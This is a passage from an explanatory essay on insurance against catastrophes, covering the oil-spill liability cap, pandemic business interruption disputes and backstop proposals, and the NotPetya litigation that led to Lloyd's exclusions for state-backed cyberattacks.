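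That is still a lot for a company with a few wells, though a single deepwater exploration well can cost $100 million to drill. Some operators would sell their businesses or stay in shallow water, where a blowout is easier to stop. This would be reasonable if they could not afford the expected cost of their accidents, but that cost is only $10 million a year in the example. The other $17 million is the cost of holding capital, and an operator that left because of it might have been worth keeping.

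Two senators from oil states, Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Mark Begich of Alaska, sought a compromise in which operators would share the cost of a large spill. Congress could have copied the retrospective premiums that reactor owners owe after an accident, which require no capital in advance. In September 2010 the reinsurer Munich Re proposed that insurers together provide $10 billion to $20 billion of cover per spill, roughly ten times what the market then offered. This cover would have had few buyers unless Congress made operators liable for such sums.

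Sharing costs among oil companies is harder than among reactor owners. A company such as ExxonMobil can pay for its own spills, so it would gain little from a pool and might have to pay for a careless competitor's. In 2010 the largest companies did commit $1 billion to shared equipment for capping deepwater wells, which should make a long spill less likely but does not pay claims.

Taxpayers for Common Sense noted that witnesses and legislators at the hearings on the commission's report mostly agreed that the cap was too low. Congress still did not raise it.

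### The cap in 2026

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management has raised the cap only for inflation. The cap rose from $75 million to $133.65 million in January 2015, to reflect price rises since 1990 (Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, 2014), and then to $137.7 million in 2018. It has been $167,806,900 since 15 May 2023 (Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, 2023). The agency must check the figure against inflation at least every three years, so another review is due in 2026, but its *Published Rules* listed no later change by the middle of that year. In real terms, the cap is about where Congress set it in 1990.

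Under the Act, an operator still cannot be required to show that it could pay more than $150 million, and that limit does not rise with inflation. A small operator can therefore owe more in capped damages alone than it had to show it could pay, and clean-up costs are additional.

Congress raised the Fund's limit per spill to $1.5 billion in a law for 2023. The Fund's balance reached $9.6 billion in September 2024. The barrel tax expired on 31 December 2025, and The Tax Adviser still described it as expired in June 2026. The Fund continues to earn interest, and it receives $76 million a year from a Deepwater Horizon penalty settlement until 2031.

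### In what sense the cap failed

The cap did not reduce what BP paid, so no victim of this spill lost money because of it. It did little to protect the industry from ruin, because liability for clean-up costs is unlimited and the cap does not apply after most serious mistakes.

The stronger criticism of the 1990 Act is that it let companies drill wells that could cause tens of billions of dollars in harm after showing that they could pay $150 million. Gulf residents were compensated because the leaseholder was one of the richest companies in the world and was under heavy political pressure, neither of which the Act had provided for.

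Abolishing the cap would make large, solvent companies pay in full in the rare case where they had broken no rule. That seems fair, but it would help a small operator's victims least. Raising the required proof of financial responsibility would help them more, and would be workable if Congress let operators meet the requirement through a pool. Lifting the Fund's limit per spill would be simpler. If the Fund could have spent its whole $9.6 billion on the small operator's spill, it and the operator together would have covered about 22% of the cost, compared with less than 4% under today's limit.

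## 2003 to 2021: Pandemic exclusions and the backstop that was not built

When governments closed restaurants, shops and theatres in March 2020 to slow COVID-19, most owners had no insurance for the income they lost. American property insurers had been excluding viruses since 2006, after a much smaller epidemic, and Congress had created no backstop for pandemics like the one it had for terrorism. Thousands of owners sued their insurers. Congress considered a backstop for future pandemics but never passed one, and spent hundreds of billions of dollars on aid instead.

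### From SARS to the virus exclusion

Business interruption insurance replaces the profit a company loses while it can't operate, and pays costs that continue, such as rent and wages. It normally comes with property insurance and pays after events such as a fire. Some policies also cover closures due to disease. Insurers added this cover with local outbreaks in mind, such as food poisoning in a hotel kitchen.

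In 2003 SARS, a coronavirus that killed about 800 people, emptied hotels across East Asia. The Mandarin Oriental hotel group collected about $16 million from its insurers. Other businesses in Hong Kong had a policy that covered losses from a "notifiable" disease, one that doctors must report to the authorities, within 25 miles of their premises. They relied on this clause because they had no SARS cases on their own premises, according to Clyde & Co's *Hong Kong Insurance Update* (2012). Hong Kong's highest court held that their cover began only on 27 March 2003, the day SARS became notifiable.

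The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard wordings that many US insurers use. In July 2006, it told insurers in a circular that it was filing a new exclusion for viruses and bacteria with state regulators (Podoshen, 2006, *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus*). The small-business version, ISO's *Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus or Bacteria* (2006), expressly applies to lost income and to closures ordered by the authorities. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that a second drafting body filed a similar exclusion that November with an avian flu pandemic in mind.

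Companies could still buy pandemic cover separately. In 2018 the broker Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and Metabiota, a company that modelled epidemics, launched a policy called PathogenRX for businesses such as hotels and airlines. Few companies bought it, because most managers had never lost money to an epidemic and the premium was hard to justify to a finance director. In February 2020, as the new virus spread, ISO drafted two optional forms that gave limited cover for coronavirus closure orders. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2020), ISO supplied no estimates of expected losses to help insurers set a price.

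### Why pooling fails

In the earlier example, a reinsurer cut the premium from $100,000 per policy to about $12,700 by pooling 100 independent risks of a $10 billion loss. If one pandemic causes all 100 losses, the reinsurer faces a single loss of $1 trillion. The pricing formula then gives a premium of $100,000 again, so pooling regions does not lower it.

A pandemic also reduces the value of the investments that insurers hold to pay claims. American share prices fell by about a third between 19 February and 23 March 2020. Losses from closed businesses continue until the authorities let them reopen, and insurers cannot predict when that will happen from medical data alone.

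Trout points out that life insurers include pandemics in their models and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers had failed to foresee long lockdowns. But life insurers also faced an easier risk. American deaths rose by less than a fifth in 2020, and many of those who died were old and had little life insurance. Business interruption insurers can go from receiving almost no claims to receiving them from most of the restaurants in a country within a week.

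Trout classes the business interruption losses as "unknown unknowns", risks that insurers had not considered. That description fits the length of the lockdowns but not the American market as a whole, where ISO's circular had named SARS and influenza 14 years earlier.

### The physical loss dispute in the United States

The University of Pennsylvania's law school has tracked American lawsuits over COVID-19 insurance since 2020. By the end of February 2022 it had found about 2,227, including 1,974 over business interruption, according to Claims Journal (2022). Insurers had won more than 78% of the 194 rulings on motions to dismiss that the article counted. InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers (mostly) successful on COVID-19 business interruption lawsuits* reported that the number of suits later levelled off just short of 2,500.

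These totals are incomplete. The Covid Coverage Litigation Tracker's *FAQs* (2020) state that no database covers all state courts and that the project expects to miss many state cases. Policyholders generally did better in state courts than in federal ones, so the tracker may slightly overstate insurers' success.

Most of the cases depended on the words "direct physical loss or damage". An American property policy typically pays for lost income only if physical loss or damage to property caused it. Chief Justice Guerrero's opinion for the California Supreme Court in *Another Planet Entertainment, LLC v. Vigilant Insurance Company* (2024), a case about concert venues that had lost more than $20 million, describes the dispute in detail.

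The venues' owner argued that droplets carrying the virus bonded with surfaces and so altered the property. Guerrero accepted that damage can be microscopic, but held that it must harm the property itself. Petrol vapour can soak into a building and make it uninhabitable, but a cleaner can wipe away a virus. In an early New York case, a federal court made the same point, saying that the virus "damages lungs. It does not damage printing presses" (Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Where We Stand*).

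The owner also argued that losing the use of its venues should count as a physical loss. Guerrero replied that a closure order restricts what an owner may do with a building but does not change its condition. She also relied on the policy's "period of restoration", the time for which it pays. That period includes the time needed to repair or replace the property, and a concert hall that has only been closed needs no repair.

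Policyholders reasonably asked why insurers had needed to exclude viruses in 2006 if "physical loss" had never included them. In a brief to the same court, California Pizza Kitchen (2023) and other businesses said that the industry had written the exclusion in response to its own losses, and that Vigilant had chosen not to attach it. ISO, however, had said in its circular that property policies had not paid for contamination by disease and that insurers wanted to prevent attempts to stretch their coverage. Most courts accepted that an insurer may exclude something its policy never covered.

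The virus exclusion was enough to defeat many claims without this argument. Anderson Kill (2022), a law firm that represents policyholders, estimated that 17% of policies had no broad virus exclusion. Policyholders without the exclusion usually lost too, because their policies still required physical loss. Alston & Bird, a law firm that represented one of the insurers, counted at least 20 state supreme courts that had ruled for insurers.

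North Carolina's Supreme Court broke with other courts in December 2024, when it held that restaurants had suffered a physical loss because government orders restricted the use of their premises. The same day, it enforced a contamination exclusion against another business. McGuireWoods' *North Carolina Supreme Court Unlocks the Door to COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage* (2024) names Vermont's as the only other state supreme court to side with policyholders. Robinson Cole's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025), written for insurers, counts North Carolina as their only defeat. The counts differ because the Vermont court decided only that a shipbuilder's claim could proceed, and it agreed with most courts that a closure order alone was not a physical loss. Robinson Cole expects the North Carolina ruling to cost insurers little because the time limits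 for new suits there have passed.

### One case within 25 miles

British disease clauses did not require physical damage. Most small businesses had only basic policies without such clauses, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' conduct, estimated that 370,000 policyholders might have a claim. The FCA took eight insurers to court over 21 sample policy wordings. In its *Particulars of Claim*, it pleaded that the clauses it relied on contained no pandemic exclusion.

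A typical clause covered losses resulting from a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the premises. Insurers argued that the government had closed businesses because of cases all over the country, so the lockdown would have happened even without the cases within any one 25-mile circle. Under the usual "but for" test, the local cases would therefore not have caused the losses.

In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected the insurers' argument that the cases within a policy's radius had not caused the lockdown because it would have happened without them. By that test, the court reasoned, the cases in every other area would be ruled out too, and no cases would have caused the lockdown. The court compared the problem to 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 could have done it. No single person was needed, but each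 helped to cause the crash. The court held in January 2021 that every case known before the lockdown was an equally effective cause of it, so a business had only to show that there had been at least one case within its radius.

The Supreme Court also rejected an argument for reducing the payments. Policies calculate lost income by comparing a business's income with the previous year's and adjusting for "trends" that would have affected the business anyway. Suppose a restaurant earned £100,000 in the spring of 2019 and nothing during the lockdown. An insurer might say that the national epidemic would have cut its income to £10,000 even without local cases, so it owed only £10,000. The court held that the comparison must assume there had been no pandemic at all, so the restaurant's loss would be £100,000.

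In its 2021 judgment on pandemic business interruption insurance, the UK Supreme Court overruled a 2010 High Court decision about a hurricane-damaged hotel in New Orleans. The High Court had let the insurer deduct the income the hotel would have lost anyway because the hurricane had also devastated the city. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt, who wrote the main 2021 judgment, had both decided the hotel case in the insurer's favour, Hamblen as the High Court judge and Leggatt as an arbitrator.

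According to a summary on JD Supra, 14 of the 21 wordings provided cover in principle. Insurers eventually paid well over £1 billion. Clauses covering disease within 25 miles carried accumulation risk, because in a pandemic nearly every circle of that radius contains a case and insurers must pay on nearly all the policies at once. Such a circle takes in almost 2,000 square miles, about 4% of England, and an insurer might reasonably have thought that the clause limited its loss to one outbreak.

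### Could American insurers have paid?

In the spring of 2020, legislators in several American states proposed making insurers pay for business closures whatever their policies said. The industry's main trade association estimated in response that small businesses were losing $255 billion to $431 billion a month. It put the capital of all American home, car and business insurers at about $800 billion, which would have covered those losses for two to three months.

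The association was lobbying against the bills, and its range looks too high. In the second quarter of 2020, American output was roughly $180 billion a month below its level at the end of 2019. Business interruption insurance replaces profits and continuing costs, including wages, which together are close to a company's contribution to national output. Small companies' losses alone could exceed the fall in national output only if other businesses, such as online retailers, gained a great deal.

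If insurers had paid $180 billion a month, their capital would still have run out in less than five months. But by industry estimates, only about a third of small businesses had business interruption cover. If insurers had paid a third of that amount, their capital would have lasted about 13 months, although they also needed it to pay for house fires and car crashes. The industry was right that it could not insure every business against a pandemic, but paying on the policies it had already sold would probably have caused severe losses rather than immediate ruin.

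### The Pandemic Risk Insurance Act and its rivals

In May 2020 Representative Carolyn Maloney of New York introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, modelled on the terrorism backstop of 2002. Insurers that chose to join would have had to offer business interruption cover for pandemics from January 2021. After industry losses passed $250 million, each insurer would have paid a deductible of 5% of its yearly premiums and 5% of the losses above that. The government would have paid the other 95%, up to a ceiling of $750 billion a year for the whole programme.

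Three trade associations for insurers and agents instead proposed the Business Continuity Protection Program. Companies would buy contracts that paid up to 80% of their payroll and other running costs for three months once the president had declared a viral emergency and the authorities had ordered them to close. Insurers would sell the contracts, and the government would bear all the losses.

Chubb, a large insurer, offered a third plan in July, with ceilings of $750 billion for small businesses and $400 billion for larger ones. Insurers would have borne up to $15 billion at first, with that limit rising to $30 billion over 20 years.

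The table shows how each plan would divide $500 billion of covered losses. For Maloney's bill, it assumes that every insurer joins and that together they collect $250 billion in premiums a year, the figure used earlier for terrorism.

| Plan | Insurers pay | Government pays |
|---|---|---|
| Maloney's bill | $37 billion | $463 billion |
| Chubb | up to $15 billion | at least $485 billion |
| Trade associations | 0 | $500 billion |

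The government would have paid most of the losses under every plan. Even Maloney's bill, which asked the most of insurers, would have had them pay about 7%. The plans differed on whether insurers should bear any loss, and so have a reason to price the risk, or only sell government coverage and process claims. Brokers, retailers and restaurant groups supported Maloney's bill. Insurance trade associations opposed it, arguing that private insurers could not cover a pandemic at all.

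None of the plans became law. The industry was split, and the plans would have covered only future pandemics, while the businesses lobbying Congress needed money for the current one. By the time Maloney reintroduced her bill in late 2021, vaccines were widely available and the urgency had passed. France shelved a similar plan at the end of 2020, after businesses objected to a new compulsory charge.

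### Aid after the event

The Paycheck Protection Program, which Congress created in March 2020, lent small businesses up to two and a half months of payroll costs. The government forgave a loan if the borrower spent enough of it on wages. Lenders began taking applications a week after the president signed the law, and the first $349 billion ran out in 13 days. The program eventually lent about $800 billion.

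The best argument for aid over a backstop is that nearly every eligible business could get the money. Few companies bought pandemic insurance in 2018, and about 40% of Marsh's large American clients still go without terrorism cover. A voluntary scheme would have left many restaurants uninsured, and Congress would have faced the same demand to rescue them. Aid was also quicker than litigation, which took about ten months from the first lockdown in the British test case and more than four years for North Carolina's restaurants.

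*The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (2022), by the economist David Autor and colleagues, estimated that only 23% to 34% of the program's money reached workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The rest went mainly to business owners and shareholders. The paper put the cost of saving one job for a year at $169,000 to $258,000. In 2023 the Small Business Administration's inspector general estimated that $64 billion of the loans were potentially fraudulent.

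Much of the waste came from the formula. At first, borrowers did not have to show that their sales had fallen. A software company with a monthly payroll of $100,000 and no loss of customers could borrow $250,000, the same as a closed restaurant with the same payroll, though insurance would have paid the software company nothing. In December 2020 Congress began requiring a 25% fall in revenue, but only for second loans.

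Aid therefore reached businesses faster than a voluntary backstop would have, but it was targeted much less well. Better targeting didn't require insurance, however. Autor and colleagues point out that other rich countries targeted their aid more precisely because they already had systems for tracking wages and hours. Of the American plans, the trade associations' proposal came closest to this kind of preparation, since it would have settled the formula and enrolled businesses before a pandemic. But free aid on the scale of 2020 gives owners little reason to pay for such a scheme next time.

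Governments did build a few narrow guarantees. Insurers excluded COVID-19 from new film and television policies in 2020, and producers could not raise finance without cover. In July the British government set aside £500 million to compensate productions interrupted by illness or restrictions. The fund paid at most £5 million per production and supported more than 1,000 before it closed in 2022. A later British scheme for concerts and festivals, which insurers sold with government reinsurance, paid only if the authorities banned an event. Organisers complained that it did not help if social distancing left too small an audience to cover their costs.

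## 2017 to 2026: NotPetya and the exclusion of state cyberattacks

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya disabled computers at companies around the world. Some victims claimed on their ordinary property insurance. Their insurers argued that Russia had carried out the attack and that the policies excluded war. American courts rejected that argument in the largest case. Insurers at Lloyd's of London have since rewritten their cyber policies to explicitly exclude the worst state attacks, and the American government has been considering for more than four years whether to cover cyber catastrophes itself.

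### The attack and the claims

The attackers broke into the systems of a Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, a program businesses used to send tax data to the government, and hid a backdoor in its routine updates. Merck, an American drug company, ran the program on a server in Ukraine. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), NotPetya reached about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end. It encrypted their files and demanded a ransom, but most victims could not recover their files.

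The malware spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, later confirmed to *Wired* an official estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018, eight months after the attack. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence, alleging that they had acted "for the strategic benefit of Russia" (Kennedys, *What is Hostile or Warlike?*).

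Merck put its loss at about $1.4 billion (Carrier Management, 2023). It had 26 property policies in three layers, which together covered $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible, so its insurers stood to pay about $1.25 billion. The policies counted corrupted data and software as physical damage, so Merck avoided the argument over physical loss that defeated most American pandemic claims. But the policies did not mention cyberattacks by governments, and the insurers had apparently never priced that risk.

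Mondelez, which makes Oreo biscuits, claimed more than $100 million from Zurich, its property insurer. Zurich also refused to pay because of the war exclusion, and Mondelez sued in Illinois in 2018.

### "Hostile or warlike action"

Merck's policies excluded loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Kroll, a security company that advised the insurers, concluded that people working for Russia had very likely organised the NotPetya attack. Most of the insurers then denied the claim. Merck settled with many of them, but eight were still contesting the claim when the appeal court ruled, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023). Those eight disputed $699 million, a little under 40% of Merck's total cover.

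The parties disagreed about whether Russia was responsible, but the New Jersey courts never had to decide. In December 2021 the trial judge held that the exclusion would not apply even if it was. No court had applied a war exclusion to anything similar. The insurers also knew that state cyberattacks had become more common but had left the wording largely unchanged for years, so Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to cover only traditional warfare.

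On appeal, the insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit and relied on "hostile", which they defined as showing ill will or a desire to harm. The insurers' trade association went further and argued that the exclusion covered any unfriendly act by a state. Under that reading, an insurer could refuse to pay for a warehouse that a foreign agent had burnt down out of spite.

The appeal court rejected this reading in May 2023. Judges interpret exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts in the policyholder's favour, and the court held that "hostile or warlike action" requires military action. It looked at how earlier courts had treated similar wording:

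| Event | Did the court treat it as war? |
|---|---|
| A military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burnt it | Yes |
| Agent Orange, a herbicide, harmed American soldiers in Vietnam | Yes |
| Two cargo ships in a wartime convoy collided through bad navigation | No |
| Hijackers blew up an empty Pan Am airliner | No |

The convoy case is the most useful comparison. The ships were sailing together only because of the war, but the court blamed the collision on the navigators. The New Jersey judges thought an attack on an accounting program was also too far removed from any military objective.

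Kennedys, a law firm that often acts for insurers, calls the distinction between physical and cyber warfare arbitrary. The court also described the attack as falling "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict", which is doubtful, because Russian-backed forces had been fighting Ukraine in the east of the country since 2014. The judges declined to say which cyberattacks the old wording might exclude, so an attack that shut down a country's air defences during an invasion could still be excluded.

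The insurers took the case to New Jersey's Supreme Court. In January 2024, shortly before the hearing, Merck and the remaining insurers settled on undisclosed terms. Mondelez and Zurich had done the same in October 2022, during their trial. Neither case therefore produced a ruling from a state's highest court, though the New Jersey appeal decision remains a published precedent.

### The end of silent cover

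Regulators in London acted before the courts ruled. In January 2019 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers' finances, told insurers to plan how to reduce their unintended cyber exposure. That July Lloyd's, in *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (2019), ordered its syndicates, the separate groups of investors that write insurance there, to make clear in every policy whether cyber losses were included or excluded. The order applied to policies covering the customer's own property from 1 January 2020, and to liability insurance and reinsurance in phases over 2020 and 2021.

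The affected policies included those covering factories, ships, cargo, fine art, yachts, livestock and nuclear sites. One piece of malware could cause claims under several of these at once, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 had done. The order also covered accidents such as lost data. If local law prevented an insurer from changing a policy, Lloyd's expected the insurer to count the policy as covering cyber losses when it added up its exposure.

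Insurance Journal reported a scenario in which malicious email spread an attack worldwide and caused $85 billion to $193 billion in economic damage, at least eight times the estimate for NotPetya.

Lloyd's let insurers sell the cover as long as they did so deliberately. A customer whose property insurer excluded cyber losses would need a separate cyber policy, and that market was small. The Federal Insurance Office's *Potential Federal Insurance Response to Catastrophic Cyber Incidents* (2022) put American cyber premiums at about $4 billion in 2020. Merck's claim alone would have used almost a third of that.

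### What Lloyd's requires insurers to exclude

In August 2022 Lloyd's told syndicates to add an exclusion for state-backed attacks to standalone cyber policies from 31 March 2023. Market Bulletin Y5381 opened by demanding a clause excluding losses from "any state backed cyber-attack", but its detailed requirements, which Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) describes, were narrower. A policy had to exclude war, and state-backed attacks that significantly impaired a state's ability to function or its security. It also had to define its terms and set out how the parties would decide who was responsible for an attack.

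The Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for the market's underwriting businesses, published four model clauses in November 2021 and revised them in January 2023. All four exclude war, but they differ on cyberattacks outside a war, especially those that turn a country into an "impacted state". *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3* defines an impacted state as one where an attack has had a major detrimental impact on the state's security, or on its functioning by affecting essential services such as banks, hospitals and utilities.

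The table shows whether a company could collect if its insurer had proved that a state was behind the attack. It assumes that the company's computers are outside both the impacted state and any country at war.

| Wording | Attack cripples no state | Attack cripples another state | Attack is part of a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | No | No | No |
| Clause 2 | Yes, up to a lower limit | No | No |
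| Clause 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Clause 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Type 4" wording, which Lloyd's has since banned | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Clause 1, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), is the strictest. Its definition of a cyber operation includes copying information. If a foreign intelligence service copied a hotel chain's guest records and damaged nothing, the chain would have to pay for the lawyers and the letters to guests itself. Clause 2 leaves blanks for a limit on each state attack and another for the whole policy period, so the insurer can sell some cover and still know its maximum loss.

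NotPetya would be a hard case under *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*. It disrupted banks, ministries and transport in Ukraine, so an insurer could plausibly call Ukraine an impacted state. Clause 4 restores cover for computers outside the impacted state, which would include most of Merck's, but not if the attack was "part of a war". Merck's $1.4 billion claim would then have depended on whether NotPetya was part of the fighting in eastern Ukraine, which the parties could have disputed for years.

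Insurers and brokers have also written their own versions, which the association checks and sorts by type. Its *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists about 30, of which some 20 are "Type 3", the group that includes Clause 4. Clause 1 is the only "Type 1" entry. The list counts wordings, not policies, so it is only a rough guide to what companies buy, but it suggests that Clause 1's total exclusion has been unpopular. In May 2022, Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* had quoted a market participant who thought Clause 1 would suit many contracts and Clause 4 would cause the most hesitation.

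Several of the wordings are more generous still, because they do not count an attack that harms only the insured company as crippling a state, even if that company runs an essential service. Lloyd's wants to know how insurers that use these wordings control their exposure.

Lloyd's tightened the rules in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024). From July 2024 it banned policies with no suitable exclusion, and from January 2025 it also banned Type 4 wordings, which cover a war's effects on companies outside the warring states. Insurers that want to cover cyber war must now do so openly. In July 2026, *Risk Codes Guidance and Mapping Notes* (2026) created a separate accounting category for policies that expressly cover cyber war, starting with business for 2027. Lloyd's evidently expects somebody to sell such policies, so insurers do not regard the risk as uninsurable at every size. Lloyd's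 has yet to show how much of it they will take.

### How an insurer proves who did it

An exclusion that depends on the attacker's identity needs a rule for establishing it. The wordings offer different ones.

| Wording | What counts as evidence | Payment while the answer is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model clauses, 2021 | First, the view of the government where the affected computer is located | None |
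| Model clauses, 2023, "A" versions | Any objectively reasonable evidence, which may include a government's statement | No special rule |
| Model clauses, 2023, "B" versions | No rule | No special rule |
| Munich Re, 2023 | The view of the impacted state's government, or else a reasonable inference by the insurer | No special rule |

Under the 2021 clauses and the "A" versions, the insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies. The "B" versions leave this to the general law, which in most countries also puts the burden on the insurer. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) is less clear because two of its provisions overlap. One lets the insurer rely on a reasonable inference if the impacted state has not blamed anyone. The other requires the insurer to use other evidence to prove who was responsible if that state does not name an attacker or takes unreasonably long to do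 so. An insurer and its customer could therefore each rely on a different provision.

The 2021 rule was the harshest for policyholders. The original version of *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* let the insurer rely on an inference about who was responsible until the relevant government attributed the attack, and provided that "no loss" would be paid in the meantime. After NotPetya, policyholders would have waited eight months for the American government's attribution. The 2021 version also excluded retaliatory cyberattacks between any of seven named powers, including China, Russia and the United States, if at least two of them became impacted states. The association dropped both provisions in 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2023).

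The same article describes the "B" versions as the radical change, because they do not address attribution and so fall short of what Lloyd's asked for. Syndicates may still use them, but must tell Lloyd's how they expect to determine attribution.

### An attack of disputed origin

Suppose attackers disable a payment service whose servers are all in the Netherlands. Dutch hospitals and banks cannot make payments for a week, and shops in 40 other countries lose sales. Security researchers suspect a foreign intelligence service. The accused government denies it, and the Dutch government says nothing. A Spanish retailer loses $20 million and has a cyber policy with a limit high enough to cover the loss.

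The insurer has to prove that a state directed or controlled the attackers. The best evidence may be intercepted messages that no intelligence agency will release to a civil court. An attack by a criminal gang that a government merely tolerates does not meet the test. If the insurer cannot prove its case, the retailer collects $20 million under any of the model clauses, though a payment limit might affect a settlement under Clause 2.

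If the insurer succeeds, the retailer gets nothing under Clause 1. Under the other clauses, the insurer must next show that the Netherlands became an impacted state. The clauses give no figure for a "major detrimental impact", so the parties would have to argue whether a week without payments was enough. If it was, the retailer also gets nothing under Clauses 2 and 3.

Clause 4 should help a company outside the impacted state, but whether it does depends on where the affected computer is. The retailer's tills are in Spain, but the servers that failed are in the Netherlands. A court could restore cover by treating the tills as indirectly affected, or deny it by attributing the loss to the Dutch servers. Many companies do not know which country holds the servers they depend on.

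The dispute is a problem for the insurer too. Suppose it has sold 1,000 policies that would each lose $10 million in an attack like this, and that such an attack has a 1 in 50 chance each year. With no exclusion, the pricing formula used earlier gives a premium of about $1.09 million per policy. An exclusion with an even chance of holding up in court cuts the yearly chance of paying the full $10 billion to 1 in 100. That is still more likely than the one-in-200-year event that capital must cover, so the insurer still needs $10 billion available to pay claims, and the premium falls by only about 8%, to $1 million.

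Under that capital rule, the exclusion would need more than a three-in-four chance of succeeding before the insurer could stop holding capital against the attack. The example assumes that one ruling decides every claim, but courts in different countries might disagree. That would spread the insurer's risk a little, but customers with the same loss would be treated differently.

### Objections and replies

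Policyholders' lawyers first objected to the new exclusion's scope. Anderson Kill's *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022) accused Lloyd's of broadening the traditional war exclusion when companies already struggled to buy adequate cyber cover. The new exclusion was broader, since the old one did not stop Merck from collecting. But the New Jersey trial judge had faulted insurers for not changing their wording, so they had reason to revise it.

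Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) found the 2021 definition of war too wide. A federal appeals court had held that rockets fired by Hamas did not trigger a war exclusion because Hamas was not a sovereign state. Under the 2021 wording, Hamas might have counted as a local authority with "military or usurped power". The 2023 revision removed the reference to local authorities and required an armed conflict involving physical force, but kept rebellions and insurrections in the definition.

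The most common objection was that it is hard to prove whether a state backed an attack. Lloyd's had promised that robust wording would reduce disputes, but Today's General Counsel's *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (2022) reported fears that this difficulty would lead to more of them. Clifford Chance also expected attribution to be the most likely source of disputes. It added that syndicates could end up with different terms from insurers elsewhere, whom Lloyd's cannot bind, although Munich Re supported the exclusion. The association's web page *Cyber war clauses* warns that it gives no advice on whether any of its model clauses will be effective.

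Brokers won some concessions. Marsh's *Moving towards clarity* describes how the broker worked with Munich Re on wording that would not inadvertently exclude attacks unrelated to war.

Insurers defend the exclusion by arguing that losses from state attacks are correlated. Lloyd's argued in 2024 that a state may attack to disrupt another state's functioning, and so may design its attacks to cause failures across a whole economy. That is a good reason to limit cover, but a weaker reason to make cover depend on who the attacker was. Lloyd's itself accepts that some state attacks pose no such danger and that other events do. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No state was involved, so no war exclusion could have limited the claims.

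"Type 5" wordings partly avoid the problem of attribution. They combine a war exclusion, which applies when a state responds to an attack with force, with a broad exclusion for infrastructure failures. An insurer can establish that a power grid failed without asking who attacked it, but the customer loses cover for accidents as well as attacks. Insurers such as Chubb also offer separate cover for widespread events, which lets them set a limit on it. The broad exclusion seems better suited to the losses insurers say they fear, and both sides can understand it when a loss occurs, whereas a narrow exclusion may take years to apply.

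### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can also cover large cyber losses by selling bonds. Beazley sold the first cyber catastrophe bond, worth $45 million, to a small group of investors in January 2023. In the last weeks of that year, Beazley, AXIS, Chubb and Swiss Re sold four larger ones, worth $415 million in total. By September 2024, Beazley alone had raised $510 million through its main series.

The four bonds paid investors roughly 9% to 13% a year more than safe securities, similar to the rate Berkshire Hathaway charged in California in the 1990s. This may be partly because cyber risk, unlike earthquake risk, is tied to the stock market. An attack that stopped payments or cloud services could reduce the value of almost every company at once.

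The first bonds provided $415 million of cover, less than a third of Merck's loss and about 4% of the estimated damage from NotPetya. Most of these bonds reimburse an insurer for claims paid under its own policies, so they do not cover attacks that those policies exclude.

### The American inquiry

*Cyber Insurance*, a June 2022 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that neither private insurers nor the federal terrorism programme could be relied on to cover a catastrophic cyberattack. Insurers were excluding cyber warfare and infrastructure failures. An attack could also cause enormous losses without being violent or coercive enough for the Treasury to certify it as terrorism. NotPetya would probably not have qualified in any case, because its main target was Ukraine rather than the American public or government.

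GAO asked the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects critical infrastructure, to jointly assess whether the government should step in. If it did, GAO wanted clear criteria for cover, cybersecurity requirements for those insured, and dedicated funding from everyone in the market.

The Treasury asked for public comments in September 2022 and received 55 responses. In November 2023 Graham Steele, a Treasury official, gave a "tentative conclusion" that any federal scheme would focus on catastrophic risk and sit alongside the private market, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He also warned that a poorly designed scheme could weaken companies' incentives to protect themselves. The Federal Insurance Office (2024) then announced that the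 first phase was complete and that a federal response deserved "further exploration". The second phase, on the form of that response, began with a conference in May 2024.

Outside groups have been more definite. In June 2025 the Washington think tank FDD (2025) proposed a federal cyber reinsurance programme separate from the terrorism one. It argued that cheaper capital would lower premiums and persuade more companies to buy cover, and that recoupment would bring the cost to taxpayers close to zero. Livesay (2025) reports that RAND researchers also thought the market's limits justified exploring federal support, and wanted the government to collect data on incidents.

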